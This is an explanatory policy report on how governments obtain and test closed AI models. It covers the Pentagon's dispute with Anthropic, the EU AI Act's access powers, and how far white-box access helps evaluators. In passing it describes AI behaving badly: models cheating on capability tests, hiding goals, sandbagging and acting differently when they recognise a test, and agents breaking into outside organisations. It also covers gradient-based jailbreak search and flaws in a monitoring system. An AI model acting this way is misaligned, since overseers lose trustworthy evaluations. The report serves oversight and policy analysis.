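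Without an outside connection, the model stays as it was when it was installed. Anthropic can correct its commercial service overnight, but for the classified network it has to prepare a new version, which the government tests and approves before using it in operations. This protects the military from changes it hasn't agreed to, but a fault Anthropic has already fixed for its other customers may persist on the classified network.

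| Organisation and model | Can it copy? | Can it run? | Can it alter? | New custodian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, with o3 | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A company hosting Claude Gov | If its staff can read the files | Yes | If its staff can read the files | Yes, unless it already had custody |
| An agency using a host's copy of Claude Gov | Not through the platform alone | While the host serves it | Not through the platform alone | No |
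| An agency running Claude Gov on its own machines | If its staff can read the files | Yes | If its staff can read the files | Yes |

An agency that uses a host's copy of Claude doesn't have custody of the weights, but it is in a stronger position than an ordinary API customer because Anthropic can't block its requests. Anthropic says it could not have switched off Claude on a classified network as it did its two commercial models in June 2026. The agency depends on the host instead, but a contractor with cleared staff and large government contracts is unlikely to defy its main customer.

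### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic has always attached a usage policy to its models. The Pentagon's version prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the brief, the Pentagon did not object for more than a year.

In September 2025, while negotiating with Anthropic over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar language into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic offered to relax all but two of its restrictions.

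The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where an error could kill civilians or American troops. It objected to surveillance mainly because, it said, existing law did not yet account for what AI could be used to learn from enormous quantities of information about Americans. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out some of the conduct that worried the company most.

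Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept. The deadline was 5:01 p.m., according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. Anthropic's lawyers called the two threats paradoxical, since together they would treat Claude as both too dangerous for the military to use and too important for it to do without.

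Amodei refused on the 26th. He said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, which could choose another supplier, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the new term. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. He also required the company to keep serving the military for up to six months.

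The formal decision followed on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March, and that same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. The department would hardly have kept negotiating to use Claude if it had seen it as an intolerable danger, so these events fit a contract dispute better than the discovery of a security threat.

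### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026) explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation made under the other, a narrower defence procurement statute, in a federal court in California.

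The California judge ordered a preliminary halt on 26 March. Government lawyers in that case described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the judge that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system unless the Pentagon separately forbade that. The court set this designation aside on 27 August.

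Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court declined in April to pause the other designation. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk, which quotes its reasoning. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

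The same two judges ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that the word meant hostile and secret acts, such as sabotage by a foreign power. The majority held that the law required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

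The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its public views on AI safety, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. In the California case, the government had conceded that it would have taken no action if Anthropic had accepted the term. That concession helped defeat the free-speech claim, but it also makes the security rationale look weaker. Several of the dangers officials listed, such as the difficulty of understanding how a model works and the presence of foreign employees, would have been just as great if Anthropic had signed.

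Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked, and she warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

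The ruling left in force the ban on Claude in the Pentagon's systems and contracts. Anthropic could ask a larger panel of the same court or the Supreme Court to review the ruling, and appeals in both cases could take years. Other parts of the government have kept working with the company. In October it was among the firms contributing to a consortium for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026).

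### Could Anthropic have vetoed an operation?

In the memorandum supporting the ban, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" over the military. He noted that the company could change its models' safeguards and weights, and cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Michael wrote that the executive's question had made officials wonder whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

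The government's case is that a commander who builds a plan around a tool needs to know it will work when it is needed. If the supplier trains the tool itself and has moral objections to some missions, the commander has a reason for doubt that does not arise with most equipment, even if no one at Anthropic is malicious. On this view, Congress and the courts should set the limits on military force, and a company should not add its own through a contract.

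Anthropic answered that it had no means of interfering, because it could not access a deployed model and its usage policy was only a contract term. Amodei said he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation, and the company had offered to state in the contract that it had no veto. It also argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept its access.

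Michael replied in a later declaration that Anthropic could still affect a model's functioning after delivery, partly through its cleared engineers. The brief's answer is that the Pentagon decides whether to admit those engineers and supervises them. This is persuasive about sudden interference, since Anthropic could not have stopped Claude in the middle of a raid if the network is closed and the government controls who has access to the machine.

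The appeals court considered the versions of Claude that would replace the installed copy. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that remain "trapped in amber". The Pentagon can protect itself somewhat by testing each new version and rejecting any that refuses too much. But testers may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, and rejecting a new version leaves the military with the old one. The supplier can't veto a current operation that uses the installed copy, but it has considerable influence over what the military can do a year later because the military needs new versions.

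That influence falls well short of justifying everything the Pentagon did. The Pentagon could have ended the contract, or kept Claude out of weapons and surveillance systems, without labeling the company a security risk and barring it from other contractors' military work. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. That inquiry would have been a real burden, but the Pentagon had already given itself six months to remove the model and could have used part of that time to conduct the inquiry.

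### Whether custody would have helped

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to change the contract. Nothing in the brief or the reported parts of the ruling indicates that it also asked for the weights. The threat to commandeer Claude came closest to such a request, but the brief does not record what Anthropic would have had to hand over. Whether the law can compel a company to surrender weights is a separate question.

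The Pentagon had little reason to ask for full custody of Claude's weights, because through its contractors it already had copies that ran without Anthropic's involvement. Full custody would also have let it retrain Claude, for instance to remove a refusal if the model declined to do what the Pentagon wanted. The contract would still have prohibited the two uses, and the Pentagon would still have needed Anthropic to supply the next version.

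A government that rents a model therefore depends on its supplier's terms even when the model runs where the supplier can't access it. This dependence matters most when the government negotiates a contract or wants an upgrade. It can change suppliers, but it may have to give up a model it prefers. Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best" model, and the ban took it away from their staff. The label also pressures other suppliers to drop their restrictions, which may make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company's terms. It may equally persuade a developer that working with the military isn't worth the risk.

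Anthropic couldn't see whether the military was respecting its terms. If an analyst had used Claude to search through Americans' private data, the company might never have found out. It could rely only on the training it gave the model before delivery, the military's honesty and whatever its partners chose to tell it. When one of its executives asked a partner about a particular operation, the Pentagon used the question as evidence against the company.

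Better contracts could reduce both problems. A supplier could promise to deliver new versions for a fixed period and to give long notice before withdrawing. The agency could keep logs on the classified network and let a cleared inspector trusted by both sides check them against the agreed limits. The inspector could then tell the supplier whether the agency had complied, without revealing any operation. With such a contract, Anthropic would not have had to question Palantir about a secret raid to find out how the military was using Claude, though the contract would not have settled whether Claude should guide autonomous weapons.

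## What the law can compel: the EU AI Act and a US Senate bill

Governments have mostly got access to closed models because the developers agreed to it. Hegseth threatened to use the law to commandeer Claude but did not do so. Two legal texts would make access mandatory, though they treat custody differently. The European Union's AI Act gives officials a right of access to a model. A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 would let the Energy Department ask for the weights themselves.

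### Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The rules apply to companies that offer such models in the EU, wherever the companies are based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

An inquiry normally starts with documents. Under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (SpringLex, 2024), the Commission may ask a developer for the records the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether it is complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information.

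If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The most likely trigger is a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with the developer before requesting access. The request must include the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

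Under Article 93, the Commission may then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Recalling a closed model would mean closing accounts. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a recall, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

### Whether access includes the weights

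Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but doesn't name weights. The European Commission named them in detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted on 20 July 2026 and which took effect on 10 August. Officials may ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. They may ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The draft rules had already covered weights, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

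The Commission can therefore demand access to the weights, but that need not mean a copy. The same list includes access to the hosting machines, which nobody expects a developer to hand over. A developer could let officials work with the weights on its own premises. However, the Commission decides the technical means and conditions of access, and nothing in the rules expressly stops it from requiring a copy, though it would have to justify this as appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

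A developer might also argue in court that the detailed rules go further than Article 92 allows. That argument looks fairly weak, because Article 92 includes source code among the technical means of access, and weights are a similar kind of file.

The Commission may also order a developer to switch off any logging that records what officials do with the model, to the extent that the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require it. Such an order protects confidential test questions without a secure enclave, provided the developer obeys. But it also removes one of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend to guard against stolen logins, so the Commission would need to keep its own log.

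### Safeguards and fines

The European Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, and any expert who received a copy of the weights would become another custodian of them. The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements and any contracts with AI developers over the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who isn't independent or qualified. The rules don't set a specific level of security, but Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect the data they collect and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission's rules extend that duty to the experts.

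The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it can impose a fine. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

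The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing access is an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless.

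An American developer may have more to fear from the US government than from the EU. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could forbid the developer to serve the Commission's officials without a licence, because they are foreign persons. The developer could then pay the European fine or leave the European market, but it could hardly move out of the United States to avoid the order.

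### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models with systemic risk but leaves much of the method open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the Act in another way, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

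Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators examine a new model for systemic risks, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. They also promise that once the model is released, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, including the models' written reasoning, and will not train on the evaluators' questions without permission.

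The developer may provide this access through an API, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies, so nobody outside the company needs a copy of the weights. AISI had to obtain variants with safeguards turned off through a separate agreement with each company, whereas the Code includes a standing commitment to give outside evaluators in general a version of that access.

### How the Commission has used its powers

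The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient.

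By late November, the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

As of 6 December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. By sending these requests, the Commission has used Article 91, but there is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model under Article 92, let alone its weights.

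The incidents have also exposed a dispute about how early the Act applies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have to wait until a model goes on sale in Europe to examine it, by which time AISI would usually have finished its tests. A model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was at first, might remain outside the Commission's authority.

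The Commission also has few people to do the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while AISI had about 100. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also urged it to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

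### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require every developer of an advanced AI system to take part. The energy secretary could ask for anything the programme needed, expressly including the system's code, training data, weights and details of its architecture and training.

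A developer that refused could not sell or release the system, and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. If the imaginary developer's turnover were $20 billion, the minimum fine would take 600 days to reach 3% of it, but the sales ban would hurt the developer much sooner.

The bill would also apply earlier than the EU's Act appears to. It covers a developer once it takes steps to begin training a system, so the department could ask for the weights of a model that nobody outside the company had used.

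Under the Senate bill, a system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could be trained with fewer. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass it into law.

Under the Senate bill, developers would have few of the protections that the EU gives them. The bill doesn't require the secretary to give reasons for a request, and it provides no hearing before a fine. It also has no rules on how the department must guard the weights, who may use them or when the department must delete them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the department would not have to return what it had collected. Developers could still sue, and general US law punishes officials who leak trade secrets.

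The missing security rules are less alarming because the Energy Department would run the programme. Its laboratories guard nuclear weapons data, and Los Alamos has run OpenAI's o3 since 2025. But the department would also have to arrange independent outside assessments where feasible, and it might send the assessors copies of a model. Developers might also worry about the department's motives, because the programme would have to draw up options for controlling superintelligent AI, including "potential nationalization".

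The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later regulation. FedScoop contrasted the bill with President Trump's turn away from a safety-centred approach. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. They argued that recent attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Those attacks are a good argument for testing by someone other than the developer, but a weaker one for taking the weights, since AISI's own test environment also let agents reach outsiders.

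LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In September, the speaker of the House signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November elections. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills as still in committee. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

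### Later American proposals

Members of Congress from both parties made several other proposals in 2026. Press accounts of them describe standards, audits, testing and shutdown orders, but no duty to give the government a model's weights.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What the government would get |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, February | Cantwell and Young | Voluntary standards, and test facilities at national laboratories |
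| Great American AI Act, June draft | Obernolte and Trahan | Published risk reports, which licensed private auditors would check |
| "Kill switch" bill, July | Lieu and Moran | Power to order a model shut down in an emergency |
| Senate negotiations, September | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Power to block an unsafe release; testing arrangements undecided |

The Future of AI Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, MeriTalk reported, but Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that the standards CAISI developed would be voluntary. Maria Cantwell, one of the bill's sponsors, published principles in October that give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

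The 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI would license the private auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers would have to disclose how they protect their weights, and CAISI would receive $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The sponsors later introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

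The July bill would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department would not need a copy of the model to use this power.

The Senate negotiators wanted to make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, but that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no bill text. The negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). These powers would still go well beyond the White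 House's voluntary framework.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, and direct how companies allocate materials and services, when national defence requires it. Lawyers disagree about how far these powers reach. On a broad reading, the government could order a copy of a model's weights much as it orders steel, because the Act's definition of "materials" includes products and related technical information.

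On a narrow reading, the Defense Production Act only gives the government priority in buying things a company already sells. The Commerce Department's rules generally allow a company to reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. A developer that sells only API access could rely on this. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder because copies of their models already run on government systems, though Anthropic could still argue that its usage policy is a regular term. Forcing a company to retrain a model would require a broader reading of the Act, since the government would be ordering a product that doesn't yet exist.

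The Defense Production Act's general power to seize property lapsed in 1953, but the Act still lets the government require information from companies. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that made developers report how they protected their weights, without asking for the weights themselves. Critics said that even this stretched a law meant for managing defence supplies, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic's lawsuits concerned the supply-chain designation, so they did not settle how far the Act reaches.

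### One request under both texts

Suppose officials suspect that a model sold in Europe and the United States deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills. They want to look for signs of this in the model's internal activity, which requires white-box access. At the start, only the developer has the weights.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission would first ask for the developer's own findings. If those weren't enough, it would consult the AI Board and order the developer to give two named experts the same research tools the developer's staff use, perhaps for 30 days. The experts would record the model's activity on the developer's servers and leave with their results. The Commission could try to insist on a copy of the model, but it would have to explain why working on the developer's servers wasn't enough.

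Under the Senate bill, the energy secretary could ask for the weights and code, and the department would load them onto its own machines. It could work on the developer's servers instead, since the bill lists only what a request "may include". But it would have little reason to, because a copy would be easier to study and the bill attaches no conditions to having one.

The table uses the same invented 5% chance that any one holder loses its copy.

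| Where officials run the test | Most likely under | Custodians | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | EU Act | 1 | 5% |
| One national laboratory | Senate bill | 2 | 9.75% |
| Two laboratories and an outside assessor | Senate bill | 4 | 18.5% |

A nuclear weapons laboratory may well be more secure than the developer, which would make the added risk smaller. But other governments could follow the American example, and a developer that had given its weights to the US government would find it harder to refuse those governments. If five governments each held a copy, there would be six custodians, including the developer, and a 26.5% chance of theft. With European-style access, all five could test the model on the developer's servers while the developer kept the only copy.

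## What testers can and cannot establish without the weights

Under European-style access, officials would test a model on the developer's servers without taking a copy. They would lose some certainty, but less than might be expected, because even the most thorough tests require deep access to the model rather than a copy of it. Some doubts would remain even with the deepest access, and holding the weights would not resolve most of them.

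### Three levels of access

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access describe what a tester can do with the model itself. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine these grades with two other things a tester needs, information about the model and time to study it. Each level includes everything in the level below.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: answers, written reasoning, variants without refusals, classifiers on or off | Grey-box: also fine-tuning on the tester's data, the probability of each word, classifier responses | White-box: also all internals, and fine-tuning towards any goal the tester sets |
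| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how its safeguards work | Also the methods behind the company's own tests | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

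At Level 1, a tester checks whether a model has a dangerous skill by asking it to use that skill. Success shows that the model has the skill, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the tester can try only a tiny share of the possible questions and another wording might have worked. The model's written reasoning helps somewhat, since it can show whether the model was unable or unwilling to answer.

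A failure is more informative at Level 2 because the tester can fine-tune the model on examples of the task, which often brings out abilities that ordinary questions miss. A model that still fails is more likely to lack the skill. Access to word probabilities can also greatly reduce the number of attempts a tester needs. Suppose a model agrees to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure), and its first word shows whether it is agreeing. A black-box tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it agree even once, while a tester who can read the probabilities could find the rate in a single attempt.

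At Level 3, the tester can also look inside the model for knowledge that its answers don't show. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results.

In practice, evaluators often get less than Level 1, mainly because they run out of time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. By July 2026, the speed of development and the rising cost of computing were putting more pressure on testers, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

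Evaluators also lack information and often can't check what they receive. OpenAI once assured METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The assurance was useful, but it didn't let METR look for mistakes in the company's tests. No frontier company appears to have told evaluators more about its training data than Level 1 requires.

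With a copy of the weights, a government could keep testing for as long as it liked, though the developer might still release the model in the meantime. The copy would not include the training data or the company's test reports, and the government would have to pay for the computers to run the model.

### The case for looking inside

Researchers argued for deeper access before governments set up most of their current testing arrangements. In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading closed models had only black-box access and a few documents. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compared this to judging software without reading or changing its code.

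They argued that a model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Such tests have missed jailbreaks, as well as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Black-box testers also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

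White-box access lets testers search more directly for inputs that get past a model's refusals. They can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. They can then work out which change makes the forbidden answer more likely, make it, and calculate again, instead of trying thousands of wordings and hoping that one works.

Some professional algorithm auditors disagreed. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by an auditor whose company does black-box audits, disputed the list of limitations and complained that academics were writing about work that mostly happens outside universities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gave a fuller defence. It treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examined when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests work on any kind of system,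 carry less risk than deeper access, and are easy to repeat. The paper also held that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

That guarantee fails for a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in each, though it was reasonable for a program that screens job applications.

One of the 2024 objections is weaker now that AISI can test models with their classifiers off, which lets it study a model and its filters separately. Later research has mostly supported Casper and colleagues' broader argument. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning a model or altering its internal activity exposed abilities and harmful behaviour that questions alone had missed. The clearest results for white-box methods come from models that anyone can download, and outside testers have yet to repeat them on a closed frontier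 model.

Inspection also works fairly well for finding goals that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher giving a personal view, wrote in 2026 that testers can usually find these goals if the model is aware of them. They can use white-box techniques, or they can write the opening of the model's answer and let it continue, which requires no access to the internals. Taylor warned that today's models may be an easy case.

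How much a government loses by testing a model without its weights depends on what it wants to establish. AISI didn't need to see Mythos Preview's internals to find that it could take over a simulated company network, because the model did so. It is much harder to support a claim that a model can't do something, or has no hidden aim, from its answers alone.

Even with the best access, testers will make some ordinary errors. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A model may appear to complete a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in the test's setup. Testers can catch this by designing better tests and reading the transcripts carefully, and neither depends on who has the weights.

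### Deep access without a copy

Casper and colleagues call a tester's access "de facto white-box" when the tester can run any process on a model indirectly but can't copy its weights. Their paper lists ten techniques for testing a model and marks which kinds of access allow each one. By that count, having a copy of the weights adds little to what a tester can do.

| Kind of access | Techniques available, out of ten | Can the tester copy the weights? |
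|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 4 | No |
| Grey-box, with word probabilities | 5 | No |
| De facto white-box | 10 | No |
| Full white-box | 10 | Yes |

Only the last row gives the tester custody, and it allows no test that the row above does not. Deep access and custody are therefore different things, even though a developer that hands over its weights provides both at once. (Casper and colleagues class all fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues put the simpler kind at Level 2.)

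Developers have built some of the necessary interfaces. Companies have at various times let outsiders fine-tune closed models on their own data, adjust the models' sampling settings, and see the probabilities the models assign to possible next words. Charnock and colleagues conclude that Level 2 is clearly feasible for frontier companies today.

Level 3 is mostly unbuilt. In January 2026 they found that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. That May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing nonprofit AVERI, was still asking developers for much of it. Apollo specialises in detecting deception by AI models. The tests that still lack a working interface for outsiders include:

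- recording a model's internal activity to look for signs of deception
- using gradients to search for attacks
- altering the internal activity directly, for instance to suppress the model's recognition that it is in a test
- fine-tuning the model towards a goal that the tester defines mathematically

Anthropic has suppressed its own models' ability to recognize tests, so a method exists. The obstacle is turning an internal research tool into a service that outsiders can use without seeing trade secrets or working out parts of the weights from the readings. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from better access, but its main request is modest. It asks that when a company's own staff use a technique to judge a model's safety, outside evaluators get something equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it.

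Custody would still have practical advantages. A tester who works through an interface has to trust that the data it returns is genuine, and can run only the tests it allows. A government with its own copy could try new techniques immediately, or retest an old model years after the developer had withdrawn it. Testing at the developer's site provides some of the same flexibility. Both custody and on-site access also give a thief or a careless tester more to misuse than an interface does.

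### Confirming which model is in use

A remote tester can't tell from a model's answers which weights produced them. The developer could connect the tester to the wrong version, by mistake or deliberately. More often, the model changes after the test. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may change a model so much in the 20 working days before a release that the tested version is no longer similar enough to the final one. Giving testers more time can therefore make their findings less relevant.

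Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions it holds under, and to lapse when those conditions change. They also describe four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

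A tester can roughly check whether the released model is the version it tested by asking the same questions again and comparing the answers. Any differences may come from a new classifier rather than new weights. Even if the answers match, this shows only that the two versions are similar on those questions, not that they are identical.

A government that held the weights could hash the file and later prove exactly which model it had tested, but it still wouldn't know which model the developer was running for customers. To find out, it would need a trustworthy hash of the weights on the developer's servers. Attestation could supply one if the enclave measured the weights as well as the software. The government could then compare the tested and released models without holding a copy of either.

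Custody would do even less about models that a company uses only internally. A government with a copy of an older model would learn nothing from it about the one the company's engineers are using now. Developers use their most capable models for their own research, sometimes before anyone outside the company has seen them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a lack of awareness among the reasons these models are hard to govern, and includes secure infrastructure for informing outside authorities about them as a research topic.

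Sending evaluators into the company is more promising. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who work in a developer's offices with much the same access as its employees. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had broken into Hugging Face.

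The OpenAI visit also showed how much such access can leave out. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's head has promised a continuing arrangement.

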